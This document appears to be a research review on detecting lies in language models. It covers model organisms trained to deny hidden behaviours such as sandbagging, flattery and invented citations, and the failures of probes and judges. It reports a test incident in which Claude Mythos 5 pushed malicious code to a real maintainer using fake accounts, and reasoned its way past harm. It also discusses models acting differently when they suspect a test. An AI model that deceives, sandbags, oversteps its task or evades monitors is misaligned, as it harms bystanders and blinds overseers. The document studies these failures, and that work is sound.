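A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can test ways of detecting it. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of them from two open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assumed the user was female and others assumed the user was male, but they denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately got maths questions wrong when the user asked in English. The rest avoided helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, flattered users who seemed to work at Anthropic, invented citations about AI safety, or subtly promoted themselves. All of them denied the behaviour when asked.

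To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected the original model's reasoning and replies while it followed them. Another model made small edits for consistency. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on these replies without the instructions, so that it learned to behave this way unprompted.

They took more care than earlier researchers to check that the organisms believed what they denied. They discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they gave some organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly. For example, an organism that assumed the user was female had to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. It wrote the feminine "allée", although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

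The gender organisms made from Qwen 3.5 used their trained assumption in 60% of such tasks, and those made from Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. By comparison, an earlier organism that other researchers trained to assume the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

The researchers then asked each organism about its hidden behaviour, which it would lie about, and about similar topics, on which it should be honest. For instance, they asked a gender organism whether it knew the user's gender and whether it knew their age or hair colour. The table shows the median results for the three detectors that used log-probabilities or activations.

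| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

According to the paper, the figures for prompted lies come from the same models, but they don't match its separate results for the two original Qwen models. Those were 0.76 and 0.80 for the follow-up questions, 0.84 and 0.95 for Apollo, and 0.88 and 0.93 for Did-You-Lie. The medians in the table probably include other models. The drop is large with either set of figures, and for the probes it is larger with the original Qwen results.

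Apollo failed partly because of its cut-off. Its AUROC of 0.75 means lies still tended to score higher than honest replies. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 instead of 0.52. But finding that cut-off would require examples of the organisms' lies, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not have. The follow-up questions separated lies from honest replies so weakly that even the best cut-off would give only about 0.59.

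Training may not be the main reason these two detectors failed. Cooney and colleagues also gave the original Qwen 3.5 the instructions for the gender organisms without training it. Apollo and the follow-up questions still had balanced accuracies of only 0.50 and 0.51, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even when it was only prompted. If the follow-up questions mostly detect a general tendency to lie, we would expect them to fail here, since the same model lies about one thing and is honest about the rest. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so training does seem to have made the lies harder for it to detect.

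The judge was the most accurate method on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only replies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave a judge that reads the reasoning a large advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal what it believes. Even with this advantage, the judge did worse than on prompted lies from the original Qwen models, where it scored 0.95 and 0.97.

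Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might be useful alongside other tests. They built their organisms from two closely related models and trained them to lie by imitating a model that was following written instructions. A model that learned to lie differently could be easier or harder to detect. They also did not train any organism to evade the detectors, and such training would probably make detection harder.

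### A correction to an earlier probe result

The best-known result for the Apollo probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. The UK team, Cooney and colleagues, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code.

The probe scores every token and rates a reply by its average score. To flag 1% of ordinary replies, researchers should therefore put the cut-off just below the highest 1% of those averages. The code instead based the cut-off on individual token scores pooled from all the replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive replies detected in a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

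The correction changes how many lies the probe catches at its stated false-alarm rate, which is the figure that matters to anyone using the probe. The AUROC stays the same because the correction does not affect how the probe ranks replies.

### Access to the model's internals

Both probes, which read a model's activations, had balanced accuracies of only 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. This suggests that relying on text was not the only reason detectors did poorly on these models. Cooney and colleagues also tried a version of the follow-up question method that used activations instead of log-probabilities. On prompted lies, its median balanced accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the original.

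Probes fail in the same ways in other tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing "anti-factual" characters and reports role-play failures and spurious correlations. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples. If all the lies follow an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction, just as a speech classifier may detect the room where researchers recorded the patients.

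Some probe results are much better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that most probes had AUROCs above 0.90 when detecting sabotage by the largest models it tested. Activations can therefore carry a strong signal of bad behaviour. But researchers can often label sabotage from what the model did, whereas labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believed.

### Proving that a model believes otherwise

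To test a lie detector, researchers need replies they know are lies, so they must show that the model believes the opposite of what it said. Once they have shown this, they have already detected the lie by another method. Every test set is therefore limited to lies that some method can already detect, and leaves out those a new detector would be most useful for finding.

Psychiatrists have a milder version of this problem because, although a diagnosis may be unreliable, they can reach it through interviews, family reports and years of follow-up that don't depend on the speech marker they want to test. Researchers who study language models have few independent sources. They can ask the model what it believes, but they can't rely on the answer if the model is keeping up a lie.

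Training a model to lie does not solve this, because it may change what the model writes without changing what it believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). A detector that found no lies in such models could be correct.

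Some models are also unreliable when they describe themselves. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind many of these organisms, about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models. A model that confesses to behaviour it doesn't have may also deny behaviour without knowing whether it has it, and such a denial wouldn't be a lie.

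Researchers might avoid the problem by training a model on many documents that treat a claim as true, so that they know what the model believes. But Smith and colleagues point out that this training sometimes fails, particularly when the claim is implausible. Researchers can only check whether it worked by questioning the model or watching its behaviour, as they would with any other model.

A model's actions are often better evidence than its statements. For example, the gender organism's French translation used information that the organism denied having. Smith and colleagues expect more such evidence from models working as agents, since these models can take actions that contradict their statements.

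Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't taking the owner's beliefs into account. The equivalent test for a language model is to change what the person it is talking to knows and see whether the model still lies.

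### Testing the causes of apparent deception

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran this test and several others on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov recorded the probability each model gave to the true and false answers before the software picked one, and calls the more probable answer the model's preference.

Some researchers have used guessing games to study whether models hide or change their beliefs. Shkolnikov tested such a game by showing a model ten options, telling it to choose one secretly and having it reply only "DONE". When asked later which option it had chosen, the model gave different answers in different runs. Every run had exactly the same text up to that question, so the model could not have made a different secret choice each time. It produced a choice only when asked to reveal one, so the different answers did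 not show that it was lying or that its belief had changed.

When Shkolnikov instead wrote a choice into the conversation and labelled it secret, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%. The models could therefore keep track of a secret choice if the conversation contained one. Someone who saw only the changing answers in the first version of the experiment could easily have accused the model of dishonesty.

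False answers can also come from the random selection of tokens. Shkolnikov gave the models factual records, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether there were more than five. A model could strongly favour the true answer and still give the false one, because the software sometimes picks a less probable token. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. The problem therefore depends heavily on how someone runs the model. An observer with only text can at least repeat the question several times to see whether the false answer is typical.

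The test that varied what the other person knew was set in a simulated stock-trading company. The model played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. A manager called Amy then asked whether Alpha had received any non-public information before the merger was announced. In one version, Amy didn't know what the trade was based on. In the other, she had already seen the message containing the tip.

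Both models favoured concealment more when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though the prompt kept the financial consequences neutral. This is better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, because the models were more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it could mislead someone. It also shows that not all the apparent deception in these experiments was an accident of sampling.

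The size of the effect depended greatly on how Amy phrased the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was positive ("Did non-public information reach you?"), but only 8 and 1 when it was negative. From Qwen's answers to the negative version alone, we would probably conclude that what Amy knew did not affect its answers. A follow-up experiment on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

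Profit, the obvious motive for concealment, did not explain the results well. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment would keep or lose the gains from the trade. A model pursuing profit should conceal less when concealment costs money. With the positive question, however, the profit objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the gains and by 3 points when it lost them, and Qwen's by 9 and 4 points. The models may have associated a profit-seeking trader with secrecy instead of working out which choice was more profitable. But checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the financial consequences, so Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory.

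A final experiment tested whether the models would devise a deceptive strategy themselves. One prompt gave Alpha the goal of keeping its gains and said that the company would reverse the trade if a report named a secret source. Another added an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and leave out where the information came from. Adding the instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a motive alone was far less effective. The models may still be able to devise a deceptive strategy, but even when they concealed the tip without being told how, they could have been repeating a pattern from their training data, which contains many stories about dishonest traders.

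## What a model's visible reasoning and self-reports show about its state

A model's displayed reasoning and its answers to questions about itself are like what a patient tells a psychiatrist in an interview. They can be far more informative than an indirect marker. The judge that read the reasoning of models trained to lie reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than the probes and the follow-up questions. But a patient can leave out a symptom without the psychiatrist realising. To find out how much a model's account leaves out, researchers create situations in which they already know part of what it should contain.

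### Testing reasoning with planted hints

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random, say C, and ask again with an opening line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." They look only at questions on which the model switches to C and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the model scores 25%.

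Most recent work starts from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now old. The models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, in some cases mentioning it as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

Newer results depend heavily on whether researchers read the model's reasoning or its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, which also covers open-weight models, reports that models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and only in the answer in almost none. A user who sees just the answer would miss most of these disclosures.

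Models tended to acknowledge hints that came as a user's suggestion, but they more often followed hints in the "consistency" and "unethical" categories without mentioning them. Two scoring methods in *Lie to Me* gave rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Because the scoring method alone can shift the rate by 13 points, the 2025 and 2026 figures don't show whether models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

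Some switches would also happen without a hint. Suppose a model changes 12% of its answers when researchers ask the same four-option questions twice without a hint. About a third of those changes, or 4% of all questions, will land by chance on the option the hint would suggest. If the model switches to the hinted option on 10% of questions when given the hint, the hint causes only about six in ten of those switches. A model that always disclosed the hint's influence would then score about 60%, because the hint did not cause the other switches. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often answers change without a hint.

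A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the written reasoning is false, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model reconsider option C and find a good argument for it. If the model writes down that argument, it has given its reason for choosing C but left out what made it reconsider. Someone checking whether outsiders can manipulate the model would still want to know about the professor.

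Researchers can also test the reasoning by changing it. In earlier experiments on Claude models, researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on those steps. Another team used probes and found that some models' answers are fixed early, even though the reasoning that follows reads as if the answer were still undecided.

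### Asking about a state that researchers have set

Self-reports are harder to check because researchers usually don't know what the correct report would be. Lindsey (2026) dealt with this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model what it detected. Several teams have built on the work since it first appeared in 2025.

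To represent the concept of "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The timing matters because a model that had already written about shouting could have inferred the injected concept from its own text.

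When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. The standard versions of the models Lindsey tested almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one, so a "yes" is good evidence of an injection. If half the trials contain an injection, a "no" answer lowers the chance that one is present only from 50% to 44%.

Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept can count as verified. When the model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have made up a plausible detail.

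The average detection rate depends on which concepts researchers choose. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials each, and found an average rate of 38.2%. The model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well on distinctive things such as garlic and scorpions, and failed on irony, karma and pillows. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a similar split with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, which correctly located injections 83.67% of the time for one set of concepts and 18.30% for another. A failure to report an injected concept would thus be informative for garlic but not for irony, which means the test lacks measurement invariance within a single model.

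Models can also detect an injection without correctly identifying the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicated Lindsey's results in Qwen and Llama models, but the models often named the wrong concept after detecting an injection, and "apples" was a common guess. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 12% and 7%, respectively.

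Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a self-report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though Lindsey had written it.

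### When the internal state changes but the words don't

A model can deny that a concept was injected into it while its activations show signs of having detected the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. When asked later, the model normally denied the injection. But the "logit lens", a technique that converts activations partway through the network into predictions of the next word, showed clear signs of detection, which became weaker in the final layers.

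Changing the prompt brought much of this information into the model's answers. When the researchers included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document did more than make the model say yes to everything. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, and the information in its answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would take about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common.

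Someone who asked only the original question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections. Training can also suppress self-reports. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline introspection exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better.

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. In every model tested, the activations matched the word more strongly when the model was told to think about it, though the match was above the usual level under both instructions. You couldn't tell from the copied sentence alone which instruction the model had received.

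### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It instead submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

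UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. These reports show that such behaviour occurs, but 9 in 43 does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the model was doing a hacking task with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

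To investigate the cause, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access, starting from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others directly about the maintainer.

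With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared for a further one, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

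The result depends partly on which question is asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their statements and their actions.

The answers show that the models could recognise the harm when asked, but not that they had recognised it while carrying out the attack, let alone that they didn't care. A direct question can prompt a model to consider something it would not otherwise have considered. Similarly, a patient who tells a doctor that driving after taking a sedative is dangerous may not think of this when picking up the car keys. Depending on the model, the reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems in 43% to 89% of the runs in which the model attacked.

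Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, even though many human developers have such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

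The one-sidedness is striking but may be slightly overstated. The researchers knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice a weak argument for the correct answer.

Faulty reasoning of this kind is a different problem from withheld information. A patient can describe a delusion fully and sincerely, and a psychiatrist who believed the account would still be misled. In a similar incident during Anthropic's own testing, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model had presented it as justified in its reasoning.

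### What reasoning can add to behaviour

Displayed reasoning can still reveal differences that a count of attacks would miss. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where each model had a cybersecurity task and could attack someone outside that task. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in their reasoning when they didn't go through with an attack.

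| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

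GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe in the table's count of deliveries. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, which Opus 5.5 never did, and its main reason for stopping was practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where an attack was easier. This is useful as a warning even if the stated reasons are not always the real ones. (Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

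### Models that suspect they are in a test

The later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Better training could explain the improvement, or the models might behave well only when they suspect they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

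Psychiatrists face a similar problem with a patient who plays down symptoms in the clinic because they want to go home. The interview may accurately show how the patient behaves in interviews but poorly predict how they will behave the following week. Similarly, the more often a model suspects it is being tested, the weaker its good behaviour in tests is as evidence about ordinary use. For example, Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model never suspected a test, this result would rule out a true rate above about 1.2%. If it had suspected a test in 240 of them, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and they would rule out only rates above about 6%.

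*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because the model may have detected that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate of delivering malicious code could overstate what it would do on the real internet. We can't correct a test result for suspicion without knowing whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

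Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers usually measure test awareness by having a language model search the evaluated model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. They publish the rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case from an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

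Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss much of its awareness. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45%. The second figure may overstate how often it had noticed the test, because the researchers revealed that there was an evaluation by asking about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with the confidence probes, some of this signal may come from the wording of the prompts, and choosing the best layer inflates the score.

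Models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its own staff. Counts of these remarks in tests are therefore more informative when compared with counts from real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam and finds similar rates in both settings, except on a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

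Evidence is mixed on whether voicing a suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites an experiment on open-weight models in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on their answers.

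*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. An obviously dangerous task could both look more like a test and be easier to refuse, so suspicion may not have directly caused the difference. In one episode, a model suspected a test and wrote that refusing might be correct, but then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

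## What must hold before an output-only signal can be trusted

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results don't carry over to ordinary use. Signals of uncertainty or lying can fail to carry over for many other reasons. For a signal to work in a new setting as it did in the old one, it has to appear equally often in both when the hidden state is the same:

P(signal | state, new setting) = P(signal | state, old setting)

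The equation expresses measurement invariance in terms of probabilities, and it must hold both when the state is present and when it is absent. For a lie detector, for example, the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it flags must both stay the same.

A detector can break this condition even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones, whether or not they are lies. In the original test, 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers are long. The detector flags 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the lies and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the honest answers, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 82%. If half of the lies and half of the honest answers are long in a new setting, it flags 50% of each, which is no better than chance.

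The probability of a signal given a state is an average over everything else that affects the signal, so it can change when the mix of output lengths, topics or prompts changes.

### Failures that a new cut-off can repair

| What changes in the new setting | Earlier example | Does a new cut-off help? |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift by a similar amount | A depression classifier that gave nearly everyone in a new dataset the same label | Yes |
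| Cases and non-cases overlap more | Use of "I" and depression in Black Facebook users | No |
| Non-cases score higher than cases | Some coherence scores in Danish | No, though reversing the score might |
| Only the base rate changes | A detector moves from a test with many lies to ordinary use | The condition still holds, but a flag means something different |

A new setting can combine several of these changes. For example, a new cut-off would have helped the Apollo probe detect the lies that Cooney and colleagues trained models to tell, but it would have done little for the follow-up questions.

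Without labelled examples from the new setting, an observer often can't tell whether lies have become more common or the detector has become less accurate. Suppose 1 in 100 answers is a lie and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 82%. It flags 18.6% of all answers. If that figure later rises to 30.8%, lies may have increased to 1 in 5, or the share of lies may be unchanged and the detector's specificity may have fallen to about 70%.

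### What a flag means at different base rates

The table shows what a detector with 82% sensitivity and specificity does with 10,000 answers.

| | 1 in 100 is a lie | 1 in 5 is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 82 of 100 | 1,640 of 2,000 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1,782 of 9,900 | 1,440 of 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.4% | 53.2% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are lies | 0.2% | 5.2% |

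The detector is equally good in both columns, but about 22 of every 23 flags are false alarms when lies are rare. Most benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of lies and honest answers, so 82% of this detector's flags would be correct on them.

The 82% figure matches the balanced accuracy of the best detector on Cooney's trained liars, the judge that read the models' reasoning. But balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so detectors with different false-alarm rates can have the same balanced accuracy. A detector that flagged 65% of lies and 1% of honest answers would also have a balanced accuracy of 82%. If 1 in 100 answers were a lie, 40% of that detector's flags would be right. Anyone who wants to use a detector for rare events therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate.

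### A weak standard and a strong one

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, and these can serve as standards of evidence. Under the weak hope, a detector is one clue among several in an audit, and it may be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about belief, such as at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

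The detector in the table could meet the weak standard even when lies are rare. An auditor who read only the 1,864 flagged answers would find 82 of the 100 lies, compared with about 19 if they read the same number of answers chosen at random.

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is a lie by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The strong standard requires a 95% probability that a flagged answer is a lie, which means odds of 19 to 1. If 1 in 100 answers is a lie, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio would have to be 19 × 99 = 1,881. At 82% sensitivity, meeting the standard would allow one false alarm in about 2,300 honest answers. If 1 in 5 answers is a lie, it would allow one in about 93.

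The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a model is honest. If an auditor initially sees a 50% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a goal, that chance is still 18% after the denial goes unflagged.

Several clues can add up to strong evidence. If five detectors of this quality made their mistakes independently and all flagged the same answer, they would multiply the odds of a lie by about 1,960, enough to raise a 1% probability to 95%. But only 37% of lies would be flagged by all five, and detectors that all respond to length would provide little more evidence than one, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

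### How patients and models differ

Researchers can run experiments on models that would be impossible or unethical with patients. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times from the same starting point, or give a secret to one copy of the model and not another. They can also plant a concept in its activations and check whether its words change. Comparing a model with a copy of itself removes many of the differences between people that confound psychiatric research, such as education and medication.

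In other ways, models are harder to study. Psychiatrists already have to ask whether a marker is stable over time. *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for using biological and digital markers in clinical trials, says that few development programmes examine how a marker's performance changes with illness or treatment. It also recommends tracking the version of any device used. Language models also have versions, and a company may replace one within months. A two-year study, like the follow-up in the AMP SCZ psychosis programme, could end long after people stopped using the model.

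Training can also change how a model's words relate to its internal state. The Did-You-Lie probe detected one kind of lie well when a prompt produced it, but much less well when models had learned similar lies in training. Developers could even train a model to evade a particular detector, perhaps by accident, if they rewarded answers that the detector didn't flag. Research on patients' speech has no close equivalent.

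### Why tests should hold out whole models

We can learn a lot about a model from a thousand of its transcripts, but very little about any other model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, explains that separate replies may be independent samples of one model's behaviour, but they are not equivalent to replies from different people.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the problem, called the design effect:

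design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of transcripts per model, and ρ measures how much more alike transcripts from the same model are than those from different models (0 means no more alike, and 1 means identical). Dividing the total number of transcripts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent transcripts.

If the correlation between transcripts from the same model (ρ) is 0.1, then 1,000 transcripts from one model carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. The same number split evenly across 10 models is equivalent to about 92 independent transcripts, and across 50 models to about 345. More transcripts from the single model would hardly help, because they can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 10, independent ones.

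Replies to one prompt are related in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. Counting every reply separately would have inflated the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

Correcting the sample size doesn't prevent leakage. If answers from the same model appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can use the model's identity as a shortcut. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models had to match three handwritten exam answers with the ages and genders of their writers. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right with an average stated confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average of 67%. A classifier could predict which of these two models' matches were right largely by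 recognizing the model.

A classifier trained on answers from both models could learn that very high confidence usually means a wrong answer, because most very confident answers came from DeepSeek. Within five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers, so the rule would be little use for judging answers from a seventh model. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how accurate these models are in general, but it does show that a pooled result can easily mislead.

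Holding out one version of a model while training on its close relatives is only a partial test. Cooney's 13 models trained to lie came from two versions of Qwen. A stricter test holds out a whole model family, as a psychiatric study might hold out a whole country. A new language, persona, prompt format or task can also make a signal fail, and researchers should test a detector on each change separately so they can tell which one caused a failure.

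Recent studies cover some of these changes but rarely all of them. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes and a new follow-up question classifier for each of their 31 models, so their results don't show that an already trained detector would work on a new model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* also trained a separate detector for each of its four models, but tested the detectors on kinds of lies that were missing from the training data. Access to activations from one layer, in addition to the text and token probabilities, was crucial for detecting familiar kinds of lies. Access to more layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds.

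*Rift* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence of transfer. It reports that a probe trained on Qwen detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, even when the lies were produced in a different way. The signal also carried over to other languages, but results were mixed after controlling for length. *Rift* used activations from small models, so it doesn't show that a signal in the text would transfer.

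### Tests matched to the claim

Khalsa and colleagues want every marker to have a "context of use", a statement of what it is for and how people will use it. They also recommend deciding on the model and the analysis plan in advance, then checking calibration and testing on outside data. Corona Hernández and colleagues recommend similar steps for language markers, including estimating reliability and validating on future patients. Applied to language models, these recommendations suggest that stronger claims should require more tests.

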